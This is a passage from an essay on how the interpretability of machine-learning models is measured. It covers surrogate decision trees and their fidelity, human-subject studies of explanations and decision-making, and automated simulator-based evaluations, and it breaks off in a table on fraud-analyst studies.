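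The unit a measure counts therefore matters more than the name of the model family. For someone who has to work out a model's output, a decision tree with ordinary thresholds may have more in common with a list of rules than with a prototype tree. Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible when a researcher cites a study of trees to support a short rule list with the same kinds of conditions than when they cite it to support a linear model.

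### What a common scale would need

A scale for all families would have to start from what each kind of step costs people. In the simplest version, if a model requires $n_k$ steps of kind $k$, and a step of that kind takes a person $t_k$ seconds and goes wrong with probability $e_k$, then

$$\text{time} = \sum_k n_k\, t_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{no slip}) = \prod_k (1 - e_k)^{n_k}$$

Using the operation count means assuming that every kind of step has the same $t_k$ and $e_k$. This already looks doubtful within one family, since a new cognitive chunk slowed Lage and colleagues' participants by about six seconds and an extra line by only one. Suppose, for illustration, that people get 1% of comparisons wrong and 5% of multiplications. They would complete ten comparisons without a mistake 90% of the time, but ten multiplications only 60% of the time.

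Researchers could estimate how hard each step is from short tasks, without building a model. They could then predict how well people will do on a tree, a logistic regression and a network, and check the predictions. The most convincing test would be to fit the difficulty estimates on two families and predict performance on the third. Accurate predictions would give researchers some reason to trust the scale on an untested family. If the predictions were wrong, the errors would show whether people find networks hard for reasons that the individual steps don't capture.

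The formula would certainly need changes. A slip matters only if it changes the output. In the logistic regression for loans, mistakenly adding 1 would change the answer for the applicant with a score of −0.6, but an error of that size in either direction would not change it for the applicant with a score of 4.2. Both calculations take the same number of operations. In a tree, by contrast, a wrong turn at the first test can lead to a different part of the policy. Steps may also become easier with practice, or harder when people have to remember results instead of writing them down.

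The formula also measures only the effort of working out one output. Understanding a whole model needs a different test, such as asking whether the bank's policy ever approves someone with large debts. An auditor could answer that from the loan tree by checking each leaf that approves a loan. With a linear model, a single weight and the range of possible incomes might be enough, even if the auditor often miscalculates individual scores. Trees could be easier for one task and linear models for the other, so a measure for each task would need its own validation with people.

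## When a simple model explains an opaque one

Even a reliable scale of human effort would only measure how well people work out the output of the model they are shown. When that model is a surrogate tree for a neural network, premise 4 must also hold, meaning that someone who can follow the tree can also predict the network.

### Extracting a tree from an opaque model

The simplest way to make a surrogate tree, used by Wu and colleagues, is to fit a tree to the opaque model's outputs on past cases instead of to the actual outcomes. The tree then learns "refuse" for an applicant whom the network refused, even if she would have repaid the loan. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), researchers could build surrogates this way with existing algorithms for optimal trees, rule lists and decision sets.

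The past cases soon run out, however. If 1,000 applicants spread evenly over a tree of depth five, each leaf gets about 31 of them, which is not much to go on when choosing the next test. But anyone who can query the opaque model can invent new applicants and ask for its output. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use this to grow a tree:

1. Estimate from the training data how the inputs are distributed.
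2. Start with a single leaf, labelled with the opaque model's most common output.
3. For each leaf, generate new inputs that would reach it and run the opaque model on them.
4. Find the test that best separates the outputs at each leaf, and split the leaf where this gains most.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the tree reaches the chosen size.

The gain in step 4 is a fall in Gini impurity. If a share $P$ of all inputs reach a leaf, and the opaque model gives output $y$ to a fraction $p_y$ of those, the leaf's impurity is

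$$H = P\,\Big(1 - \sum_y p_y^2\Big)$$

A leaf where the network approves half of the applicants has an impurity of $0.5P$. A test that perfectly separates the approvals from the refusals reduces this to zero.

Bastani and colleagues prove that with enough generated inputs their tree approaches the one that the same procedure would build from unlimited data. Even that tree may imitate the opaque model poorly, because its size is limited. The trees also vary between runs. With 20,000 generated inputs, two trees extracted from the same model had the same test at 67% of corresponding nodes on average, compared with 25% for an older method. About a third of what someone reads in the tree therefore still depends on the random sample.

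### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the opaque model. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines it for a surrogate $h$, an opaque model $t$ and a set of examples $E$, which amounts to

$$\text{Fid}(h, t) = \frac{|\{e \in E : h(e) = t(e)\}|}{|E|}$$

It also gives a version that weights the examples by how likely they are. Fidelity therefore depends on who applies, as average path length does. A useless tree can also have high fidelity. If the network refuses 70% of applicants, a tree with a single leaf that refuses everybody has a fidelity of 70%.

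Partly for this reason, researchers often use other scores. For yes-or-no outputs, Bastani and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's "yes" answers that the opaque model also gives with the share of the opaque model's "yes" answers that the tree also gives. The tree that refuses everybody scores zero. Their algorithm beat CART, the standard method for fitting trees, on all 12 problems in their main comparison, but by varying margins. It scored 0.957 to CART's 0.945 for a random forest (a large set of trees that vote) trained on breast-cancer data, and 0.900 to 0.818 for one trained on prostate-cancer data.

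When the model outputs a probability, researchers can measure how far the surrogate's prediction is from it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried clinical models and built surrogates that differed from the originals by 0.126 in log-odds on average. Near a probability of 50%, that is about three percentage points. For neural networks, the difference was 0.269, or about seven points.

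Perfect fidelity is sometimes possible. The combinatorial optimization survey describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that turns any random forest into the smallest single tree with exactly the same outputs. Premise 4 then holds automatically, but that tree may still be far too large for anyone to read. In the *ReasonX* (2026) experiments, the number of leaves in surrogate trees for a whole model grew exponentially with the permitted depth. Trees that imitated the model only around one case stayed much smaller and reached high fidelity at shallow depths. One such tree would suit an applicant who wants to know about her own refusal, but an auditor would need a great many.

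Two models can also agree on outputs for different reasons. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which concerns outputs, from internal fidelity, which concerns how the models reach them. Suppose nearly all of a bank's high earners have small debts. A tree that tests only income could then imitate a network that uses only debt. Someone who traces the tree would predict the network's outputs well for ordinary applicants, but would be wrong about what happens if a high earner's debt triples. High fidelity on past applicants is therefore better evidence for forward simulation than for counterfactual simulation.

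### When a deeper tree explains better

Let $s$ be a person's accuracy in working out the tree's output and $f$ the tree's fidelity. With two possible outputs, the person agrees with the opaque model if both steps go right, or if both go wrong and the errors cancel out. If the errors are independent,

$$P(\text{agreement}) = sf + (1-s)(1-f)$$

Suppose people follow a shallow tree correctly 90% of the time and a deeper tree 80% of the time, but the shallow tree's fidelity is 80% and the deeper tree's is 95%.

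| | Shallow tree | Deeper tree |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in following the tree, $s$ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Fidelity, $f$ | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Agreement, with independent errors | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, if the errors never coincide | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Agreement, if they coincide as often as possible | 0.90 | 0.85 |

If the errors are independent, the tree with the worse depth score explains the network better. The other tree would have scored higher in a user study that only tested whether people could follow the trees.

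The last two rows show how much depends on the person's errors being independent of the tree's, which is doubtful in practice. If the tree approves someone with enormous debts, a reader who can't believe it might answer "refuse", which is wrong about the tree but probably right about the network. If this happened often enough with the shallow tree, that tree would be the better explanation after all. With more than two outputs, errors cancel less often, because the person and the tree can both be wrong in different ways. The only way to find out how often they cancel is to compare people's answers with the opaque model's outputs.

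The formula also shows where improvement is possible. Wu and colleagues' trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. Someone who traced the trees with the 97.6% accuracy found in the animal survey would predict the networks correctly about 80% to 91% of the time. Making the trees easier to follow could add at most about two percentage points, because the rest of the error comes from the trees' imperfect fidelity to the networks.

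### Trees against rule lists and decision sets

Bastani and colleagues also tested their extracted trees on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The first opaque model was a random forest that predicts whether a patient is at high risk of diabetes. Each student answered five questions about a surrogate tree with 31 nodes and five matching questions about a rule list, skipping any they couldn't work out in a minute or two. One question asked whether otherwise healthy patients over a certain age were at high risk. Another asked which group of patients a stop-smoking programme should target.

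The students answered more accurately with the tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02), although the tree was much larger. The largest reported difference was on a question about patients who take arthritis medication. Students using the rule list had to notice that only the first three lines applied to these patients, and 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree. In a second comparison, using a controller that balances a pole on a cart, a tree with 15 nodes did no worse than a decision set, and the difference was not significant.

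These results favour trees over rule lists for people who know machine learning, but participants were asked what was true "according to the decision tree", so the results measure $s$, not agreement with the forest. Bastani and colleagues also checked whether the correct answers held for the opaque models. For diabetes, all four of the tree's answers that they could check matched the forest, as did three of the rule list's four. For the controller, every answer matched.

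This is a useful check that few studies make, but it is a weak test of premise 4 because it used only a handful of questions, many of them about groups of patients. A tree can correctly predict that the forest rates most healthy 55-year-olds as low risk and still mispredict its ratings for many individuals.

The diabetes tree also had an odd branch that classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received preventive advice. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the forest itself followed this pattern; without that check, the branch might have been an accident of the extraction.

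### Varying the depth of the surrogate

*Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* (Zhang, Hall and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Cardiff University that varied the depth of a surrogate tree. The researchers told 57 psychology undergraduates that a nearly perfect AI could tell which of two regions a wine came from. The students had to learn to do the same from seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour intensity, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Each student had a tree of depth one, two or three to help, or no tree. They classified 60 wines with feedback and 60 without, and those who had a tree then took a further test without it.

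The abstract's claim that deeper trees made the AI more interpretable refers to the students' ratings. On nine-point scales, students with deeper trees rated their understanding higher and the explanation more complete and accurate. They also trusted the AI more. The students' accuracy was very similar at all three depths, and clearly better than without a tree. Students with the deepest tree took roughly three times as long to decide as those with the shallowest.

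The experiment therefore shows that a deeper surrogate can make people feel that they understand an opaque model better, though they take considerably longer to use it. It doesn't show that they predict the model better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the similar scores to a ceiling effect, since the students were accurate at every depth. Perhaps a single test already separated the two regions so well that further tests added little. The paper doesn't report the fidelity of any of the trees, so we can't tell whether gains in fidelity made up for extra mistakes. The scores also count correct classifications of the wines, which are the same as correct predictions of the AI only where the AI was right.

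The ratings could mislead someone choosing between surrogates. Students given trees of depth one or two tended to trust the AI less than students given no explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who work through a deep tree may trust it partly to justify the effort.

### The worst leaf

A single figure for the whole tree can hide a branch that is nearly always wrong. Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, argue that a reader treats each leaf as a rule, so they judge a tree by its least accurate leaf:

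$$A_L(T) = \min_{\ell}\ \frac{\text{number of cases at leaf } \ell \text{ whose true class is the one it predicts}}{\text{number of cases at leaf } \ell}$$

One of their trees predicts that defendants under 23 with at most three prior offences will reoffend within two years. On new data, the prediction was wrong for 40% of these defendants. On another data set, a CART tree had a leaf that was right only 57.1% of the time. Nemecek and colleagues built a tree of similar overall accuracy by directly maximising the accuracy of its worst leaf, which was right 86.5% of the time. Across their benchmark, this method raised the worst leaf's accuracy by an average of 7.09 percentage points over CART.

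Leaf accuracy compares the tree's predictions with the true classes, so it doesn't measure fidelity to an opaque model. The diabetes forest had an F1 score of only 0.24 against real diagnoses, and a tree that imitated it perfectly would make the same mistakes. Leaf accuracy can be adapted to measure a surrogate's fidelity by replacing the true class with the opaque model's output. Suppose 80% of applicants end at a leaf that agrees with the bank's network 98% of the time, 16% end at leaves that agree 95% of the time, and 4% end at a leaf that agrees half the time. Overall fidelity is 95.6%, but for the last group the tree predicts the network's decisions no better than a coin toss.

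That group could be one that the network treats unfairly. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) consider an opaque system that refuses every member of some group, even though the members are otherwise the same as everyone else. They show that the system's operator can push the test for group membership as far down a surrogate tree as it likes, although they had expected that test to be among the first. Someone who reads only the top levels, or who caps the tree's depth to keep it interpretable, would then miss the discrimination.

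Nemecek and colleagues limit their trees to depth four, partly because such a tree fits on a sheet of A4. They don't test the trees on people. To recover the accuracy lost by limiting the depth, they use a separate XGBoost model (which adds up many small trees) to make the final decision at each leaf. The shallow tree agrees with that final decision in 62.3% of cases on average, so even a reader who traces the tree perfectly would mispredict the combined model more than a third of the time.

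### Attributions give no procedure

A reader can at least follow a surrogate tree to a prediction for a new case. A feature attribution gives a number for each input that mattered for one output, such as "debt −0.3, income +0.1" for a refused applicant. The applicant can't work out from these numbers what the network would do if she owed 8,000 instead of 14,000. LIME's linear model comes closest to a procedure for predicting new cases, but the reader doesn't learn how far from the explained case its weights still hold.

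When a linear model makes the decisions itself, sparsity means fewer multiplications, so there is some reason to expect people to compute the output more easily. A sparse attribution has no such advantage, because there is no calculation to shorten. It is quicker to read and perhaps easier to remember, but a reader can't tell from its length whether the listed inputs are the ones that will matter in the next case.

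Researchers can supply the missing procedure, as *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) does by turning attributions into predictors and measuring how closely their predictions match the opaque model's. This tests the information in the attributions, but readers may use them quite differently. The procedure is also easy to get wrong. During development, taking LIME's weights from the most obvious place in the software's output reversed their signs, so the explanations predicted the opposite of the model's behaviour.

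Hase and Bansal tested how much such explanations help people. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The opaque models were neural networks that predicted whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again, without being able to look back. In the counterfactual test, they could see the explanation of the original case while predicting the output for an altered one. The models' outputs were right and wrong equally often, so guessing the true answer didn't help students predict them.

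Besides LIME, the methods were Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output in similar cases, a prototype method, which shows a similar known case, and a "decision boundary" method, which edits the input step by step until the output flips. A composite combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test:

| Method | Income data | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
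|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: those for LIME on income data and for prototypes in the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons, so either of these could be a false positive.

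LIME listed five features for both the income data and the reviews, but it seemed to help only with income. A likely reason is that the same facts, such as age and education, describe every person, whereas five words from one review may not appear in the next. The uncertainty is too large to be sure that the two results differ, but they don't support the idea that a five-feature explanation is equally useful for all kinds of data.

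In one failure, the network had judged a review of a "bittersweet" film to be positive, and Anchor gave the sparsest explanation possible, a rule with that single word as its condition. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and the students learned nothing from it about the new output. LIME's five words for the same review all had tiny weights, which wrongly suggested that changing them would make no difference. Only seven of 13 answers were correct after people saw an explanation. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they answered correctly.

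### Later studies with people

The closest later studies had similar results for text. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), crowdworkers saw 40 film reviews with explanations and then predicted a model's output for 20 reviews without them, but the explanations did not clearly help them predict it.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave 173 crowdworkers much more opportunity to learn. Participants guessed whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake, then edited the review to make the model less confident and watched its output change as they typed. In the training rounds, most groups also saw highlights showing how much each word mattered. The study used two models, a logistic regression and BERT, a neural network for language.

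No explanation significantly improved people's predictions of either model. For the logistic regression, accuracy was 54.5% with the model's own weights and 53.1% without them. This is a reason not to assume that linear models are interpretable, although people saw only the weights of the words in each review and had to remember them later. They did not have the full list of weights to add up into a score.

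Arora and colleagues also trained a linear surrogate of BERT, which agreed with it on 88.2% of a large set of downloaded reviews. People who saw the surrogate's weights predicted BERT correctly 60.5% of the time, not significantly better than the 57.1% without an explanation. If the surrogate was as faithful on the test reviews and people's errors were independent of the surrogate's, the agreement formula implies that people matched the surrogate's output only about 64% of the time. The surrogate was reasonably faithful, but people had no practical way to compute its output.

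The surrogate helped with editing, which is the harder kind of counterfactual simulation. When people saw both the highlighted weights and the 20 words that counted most towards each class, they flipped BERT's output on 32% of test reviews, compared with 12% for people without explanations. People who saw only the highlighted weights flipped 21%, an improvement that was not statistically significant. The longer explanation probably worked better because its 40 words applied to every review. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, where a language model made the predictions instead of a person, naming the most influential sentence helped, but naming the most influential word made little difference.

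## Whether being able to predict a model helps people use it

Premise 5 is that someone who can predict a model does better at the real task. It is less obvious than it sounds, because a loan officer who works with the bank's tree usually has its output on the screen and gains nothing by working it out again. Being able to predict the tree helps her only if knowing how it reaches its answers also tells her which answers to distrust. For yes-or-no decisions, her accuracy is

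$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,o$$

where $p$ is the share of cases the model gets right, $a$ is the share of its right answers that she accepts and $o$ is the share of its wrong answers that she overrules. An explanation that simply makes her trust the model more will raise $a$ and lower $o$. Her accuracy will still go up if the model is usually right, although she is no better at spotting its mistakes.

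### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a simulation task carry over to decisions made with an AI's help. Their two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Its judgments came with either "inductive" explanations, which showed four other meals that the AI treated as similar, or "deductive" ones, which listed the main ingredients it had recognised. For instance, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the four examples revealed the mistake.

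In the first experiment, 183 people saw each meal with its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation and an explanation, 19 had only the recommendation, and 18 had neither.

| | Example meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
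| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the first experiment, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the second experiment, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People predicted the AI equally well whether it showed example meals or listed ingredients, but they overruled its mistakes more often when it showed examples. In the first experiment, 62% preferred the AI that showed examples, while in the second, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though people caught fewer mistakes with it. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They conclude that results from simulation tasks may not predict how people make decisions with an AI, and that trust and preference may not predict how good those decisions are.

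They attribute this result to effort. Predicting an AI's answer from an explanation requires studying the explanation, but someone given a recommendation can simply accept it. People in the first experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people in the second may have skipped them.

The evidence is stronger against the ratings than against simulation. Overall accuracy in the second experiment also did not differ significantly between the two explanations. The formula gives about 74% for examples and 73% for lists. From the tie at 64%, a researcher could have correctly inferred that the choice of explanation would hardly affect overall accuracy, but they would have missed the difference in how many mistakes people caught. How much that difference matters depends on how often the AI is right. If people's rates stayed the same, the lists would give better overall accuracy once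 the AI was right more than 83% of the time.

The prediction task was also a poor test of simulatability. Because participants knew the true fat content, anyone who assumed the AI was always right would have predicted 75% of its answers, but participants predicted only 64%. The tie may therefore mean that neither explanation helped people much. The study also compared only two explanations, so it could hardly show how closely simulation scores track decisions in general.

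Explanations did help people make correct decisions. People got 46% right without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone and 74% with an explanation as well. But they would have got 75% right by accepting every recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues then had 11 people, mostly graduate students, make the same decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand. These results were closer to those of the first experiment than the second, even though the task was to make decisions. The researchers suspect that talking made people analyse the explanations more carefully. That is plausible, but graduate students may also differ from online workers, and 11 is a very small sample. Many participants said that mistakes were easier to spot with the examples, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they had examples, the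 opposite of what happened online.

### Apartment prices with an open or a hidden model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had the same people predict a model and make decisions with it. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, nearly all with help from a linear model. The simplest version was

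$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

Another version used six more features, such as the distance to the subway, but on ordinary apartments both versions gave the same price after rounding. Some people saw the weights (the "clear" model) and others saw only the resulting price (the "black box"), so the models differed only in presentation. In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of 12 more, those with a model guessed what price it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the apartment's actual price.

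People with the clear two-feature model were the best at predicting what price the model would give. The test statistics imply that their errors were roughly 0.9 standard deviations smaller than other people's, which is a large effect. But when they estimated the actual price, their estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people with the eight-feature black box (the difference was about 0.06 standard deviations and not significant). Staying closer to the model would have helped, because it was more accurate on ordinary apartments than the participants were. A second experiment divided the prices by ten, to match typical American housing, and gave the same results.

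A third experiment asked for an estimate before people learned about the model and another after they saw its price. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two estimates and $m$ is the model's price, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees the model's prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box either.

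### How seeing the weights hid a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model prices it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, far too much, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom even when there is only one bedroom. People who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's price than people with a black box did, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, even though they might have been expected to notice the problem. With a less peculiar apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model in either experiment.

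The participants knew enough to correct the model. The apartment with two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, and people without a model came closer to that price than people with one.

The researchers suggest two causes. All the numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. People may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's price, which stayed on the screen while they made their estimate. Those who could simulate the model saw a figure near $1.5 million. Those with a black box tended to assume the model would account for the layout, so their guesses were lower. If anchoring was a cause, accurate simulation directly made the decision worse.

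A fourth experiment used only the two-feature model and dropped the guessing step, but people who saw the weights still corrected the mistake less, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people's estimates improved, and there was no longer a significant difference between the clear model and the black box. There was also no significant difference in the third experiment, where people had studied each apartment before they saw the model.

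Poor simulation did accompany poor decisions in one group. People with the clear eight-feature model were the worst at guessing the model's price, worse even than people who saw no weights, and the least accurate at pricing ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only after the fact, but it holds in both experiments that measured simulation. Perhaps a model that is very hard to follow harms decisions, but making an already manageable model easier to follow doesn't help further.

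These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether people within a group who simulated the model better also made better estimates. If they did, it might be because careful people do better at both. The researchers also warn that professionals, or people working with trees or rule lists, might behave differently.

### More agreement with the AI

Several papers from 2026 suggest that explanations often change how much people follow an AI without helping them tell its good advice from its bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people accepted right advice or overruled wrong advice (appropriate reliance) in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the AI's overall advice. This rose to 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. But they had simply followed the AI more often, and it was right 75% of the time. By the formula above, following both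 right and wrong advice ten percentage points more often adds five points to accuracy when $p$ is 0.75, about the size of the gain. With an AI that was right only 25% of the time, the same change would lower accuracy by five points.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no meaningful gain in average accuracy from explanations written by a language model. People relied more on the AI's predictions, but the increase was at least as large for inaccurate predictions as for accurate ones. The persuasive explanations also made people take longer.

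Ratings of trust are poor evidence of good decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who expressed more trust in an AI were more likely to follow its recommendations, with a correlation of 0.425, but whether following them is good depends on how often the AI is right.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers should value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They describe people's ability to predict a model's output as one of several proxies only weakly tied to this purpose, and cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions. They also prove that a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the input and the model's output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it adds no information, so such an explanation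 can help only because real people don't fully use the information they already have.

That gives a limit which researchers can calculate before they recruit anyone. If $R_X$ is the best average result that anyone could achieve with the facts about each case, and $R_\varnothing$ is the best result from treating every case alike, then the most that anyone can gain over treating them alike is

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

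Suppose 90% of a bank's applicants would repay, and the best possible use of the facts about them would get 92% of decisions right. Approving everyone gets 90% right, so no explanation can raise an officer's accuracy more than two points above that baseline, however well she can predict the model. In an example about when to perform a biopsy, Guo and colleagues estimate the possible gain at roughly 25% of the baseline, so an explanation has room to help there.

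### Simulation as a minimum requirement

One reply is that simulation was never supposed to guarantee better decisions. Slack and colleagues describe their tasks as lower bounds, meaning that researchers shouldn't call a model locally interpretable if people can't run it or say how a small change affects its output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, call the ability to predict an AI a "minimal requirement". They argue that if an explanation can't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting, where they have no other knowledge to rely on, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

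Their own experiment shows that even this minimum can be hard to meet. Two hundred people saw curves with a highlighted stretch and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The AI chose based on whether the relevant stretch contained a peak or a valley. When the highlight was in exactly the right place, average accuracy was 69%, though some people did very well and others stayed close to chance. When the highlight overlapped the right place by only 70%, average accuracy fell to 54%. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct highlights could name the pattern, and some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong one. People can therefore score well on forward simulation without knowing the rule, which they would need to judge when it fails.

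The lower-bound reply seems right about the word "interpretable", but less so about decisions. The message about unusual apartments helped people correct the model's mistakes without telling them how the model worked. An aid can evidently improve decisions without making the model easier to predict. But if people can't predict a model at all, the lower bound does rule out the claim that an explanation helped *because* they understood the model.

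Researchers can also use a minimum to reject a tree that nobody can follow, and a depth limit might be a reasonable way to do that. But a minimum gives them no reason to think that a loan officer will decide better with a tree of depth three than with one of depth four if she can follow both. Lage and colleagues found similar effects of complexity across three tasks, but people simulated the model in all three, so their results don't show whether complexity has the same effect on decisions made with a model's help. Terminology can obscure this difference between predicting a model and using it. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tests people's understanding with forward and counterfactual simulation and calls these "decision tasks", although participants predict an AI rather than make a decision with its help.

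### Jobs in which people have to predict the model

Sometimes the user's actual task is to simulate the model. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a score from a risk-assessment model. The lawyer may want to check that the score was calculated correctly and argue about how much it would change if a few facts about the client were slightly different. Premise 5 then holds by definition, as long as the lawyer has the model itself, not a surrogate.

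The lawyer does need to be very accurate. Suppose 1% of yes-or-no risk classifications are miscalculated and a lawyer traces the model correctly 90% of the time. The lawyer's answer will differ from the official one in 10.8% of cases, and the lawyer will be wrong in 11 out of 12 of those. Repeating the calculation would catch many of these mistakes. Slack and colleagues counted a model as interpretable if people did better than a coin toss, but this job requires far more accuracy. A correct calculation also doesn't show that the model is fair or that its scores predict reoffending.

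A refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change is in a similar position, except that she has to find the change herself. Field workers who apply a decision rule without a computer have to work out its output themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say a simple, open model has an advantage for these workers, and a pilot for their third experiment offers some support. People who had already used the clear two-feature model gave estimates closer to its price for a new apartment before they saw that price. They had probably learned how much the model adds for each bathroom and square foot. This would help someone who later has to work without the model, provided the model is better than their own judgement, though they would also learn its mistakes.

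It is also plausible that being able to predict a model helps people who look for flaws before anyone uses it, although forward simulation is not quite the skill they need. The researchers saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. Participants who saw the same weights were less likely to correct the mistake than those who didn't. But the researchers knew about linear models and were looking for a weakness in the whole formula, while the participants were pricing one apartment at a time. An auditor's work is much closer to what the researchers did, so a test for auditors would have to measure whether they can identify where a model is likely to go wrong, instead of whether they can predict its output for the next case.

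## Replacing the human participant with a model

The measures researchers use for trees can't show whether people can follow an explanation of a language model, which has no leaves to count and performs billions of operations to produce a single word. Many researchers who explain neural networks therefore keep the simulation test but replace the participant with a second model, the simulator. It is given the explanations and predicts the outputs of the model they explain. This test is practical to repeat thousands of times, and it resembles a user study more than a leaf count does. But the result is still a proxy measure because no person takes part. Premise 2 therefore applies to it, as it does to depth, and requires the simulator's score to track how well people do.

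### How the automated test works

Suppose researchers want to test explanations of a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They would:

1. run the network on a set of reviews and record its outputs;
2. give a simulator some of these reviews with the outputs, so that it can learn how the network behaves;
3. give a second copy of the simulator the same reviews and outputs, plus an explanation of each output;
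4. have both copies predict the network's outputs for new reviews, without explanations.

If $A(E)$ is the share of new reviews on which the copy with explanations matches the network, and $A(\varnothing)$ is the share for the copy without them, the score is

$$\Delta(E) = A(E) - A(\varnothing)$$

If a simulator matches the network on 64% of reviews without explanations and on 67% with them, the method scores three points. The score is the difference between the two because a simulator may do well without any explanation. The simulator doesn't see the explanations in the last step because they can reveal the network's output. Hase and Bansal gave the same warning about human participants.

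### Simulators that learn by training

In *Evaluating Explanations*, the simulator is a neural network (the "student") trained on the outputs of another model (the "teacher"). When the explanations highlight important words, training can also push the student to rely on the same words. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) does this with a penalty that grows as the student's own explanations diverge from the teacher's. It also states the assumption behind the test, that a student trained with good explanations should simulate the teacher better than one trained with bad explanations or none.

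The score depends on which student is used, how it learns and how many examples it gets. With enough examples, a capable student could match the teacher without explanations, so even an excellent explanation would score close to zero. *Evaluating Explanations* suggests averaging over many students and several numbers of examples. That makes the score less arbitrary, but neural networks may still learn very differently from a person.

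The explanations in the same paper did not clearly help crowdworkers predict the model. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that these human results differed significantly from the automated ones, and that the automated test was not designed to replicate the human experiment. It proposes simulated user evaluations (SimEvals), which are designed to replicate a user study. In a SimEval, researchers train a model on exactly the information that participants in a planned study would see, then have it do the participants' task.

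*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared SimEvals with an existing study in which professional fraud analysts judged whether online purchases were fraudulent, using the 112 features of each transaction and a fraud model's score. Some analysts also saw the six most important features according to LIME or one of two similar methods. For each condition, Martin and colleagues trained a random forest on 1,000 transactions and tested it on 500. The table shows the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions.

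| Information besides the transaction | Simulators | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score only | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
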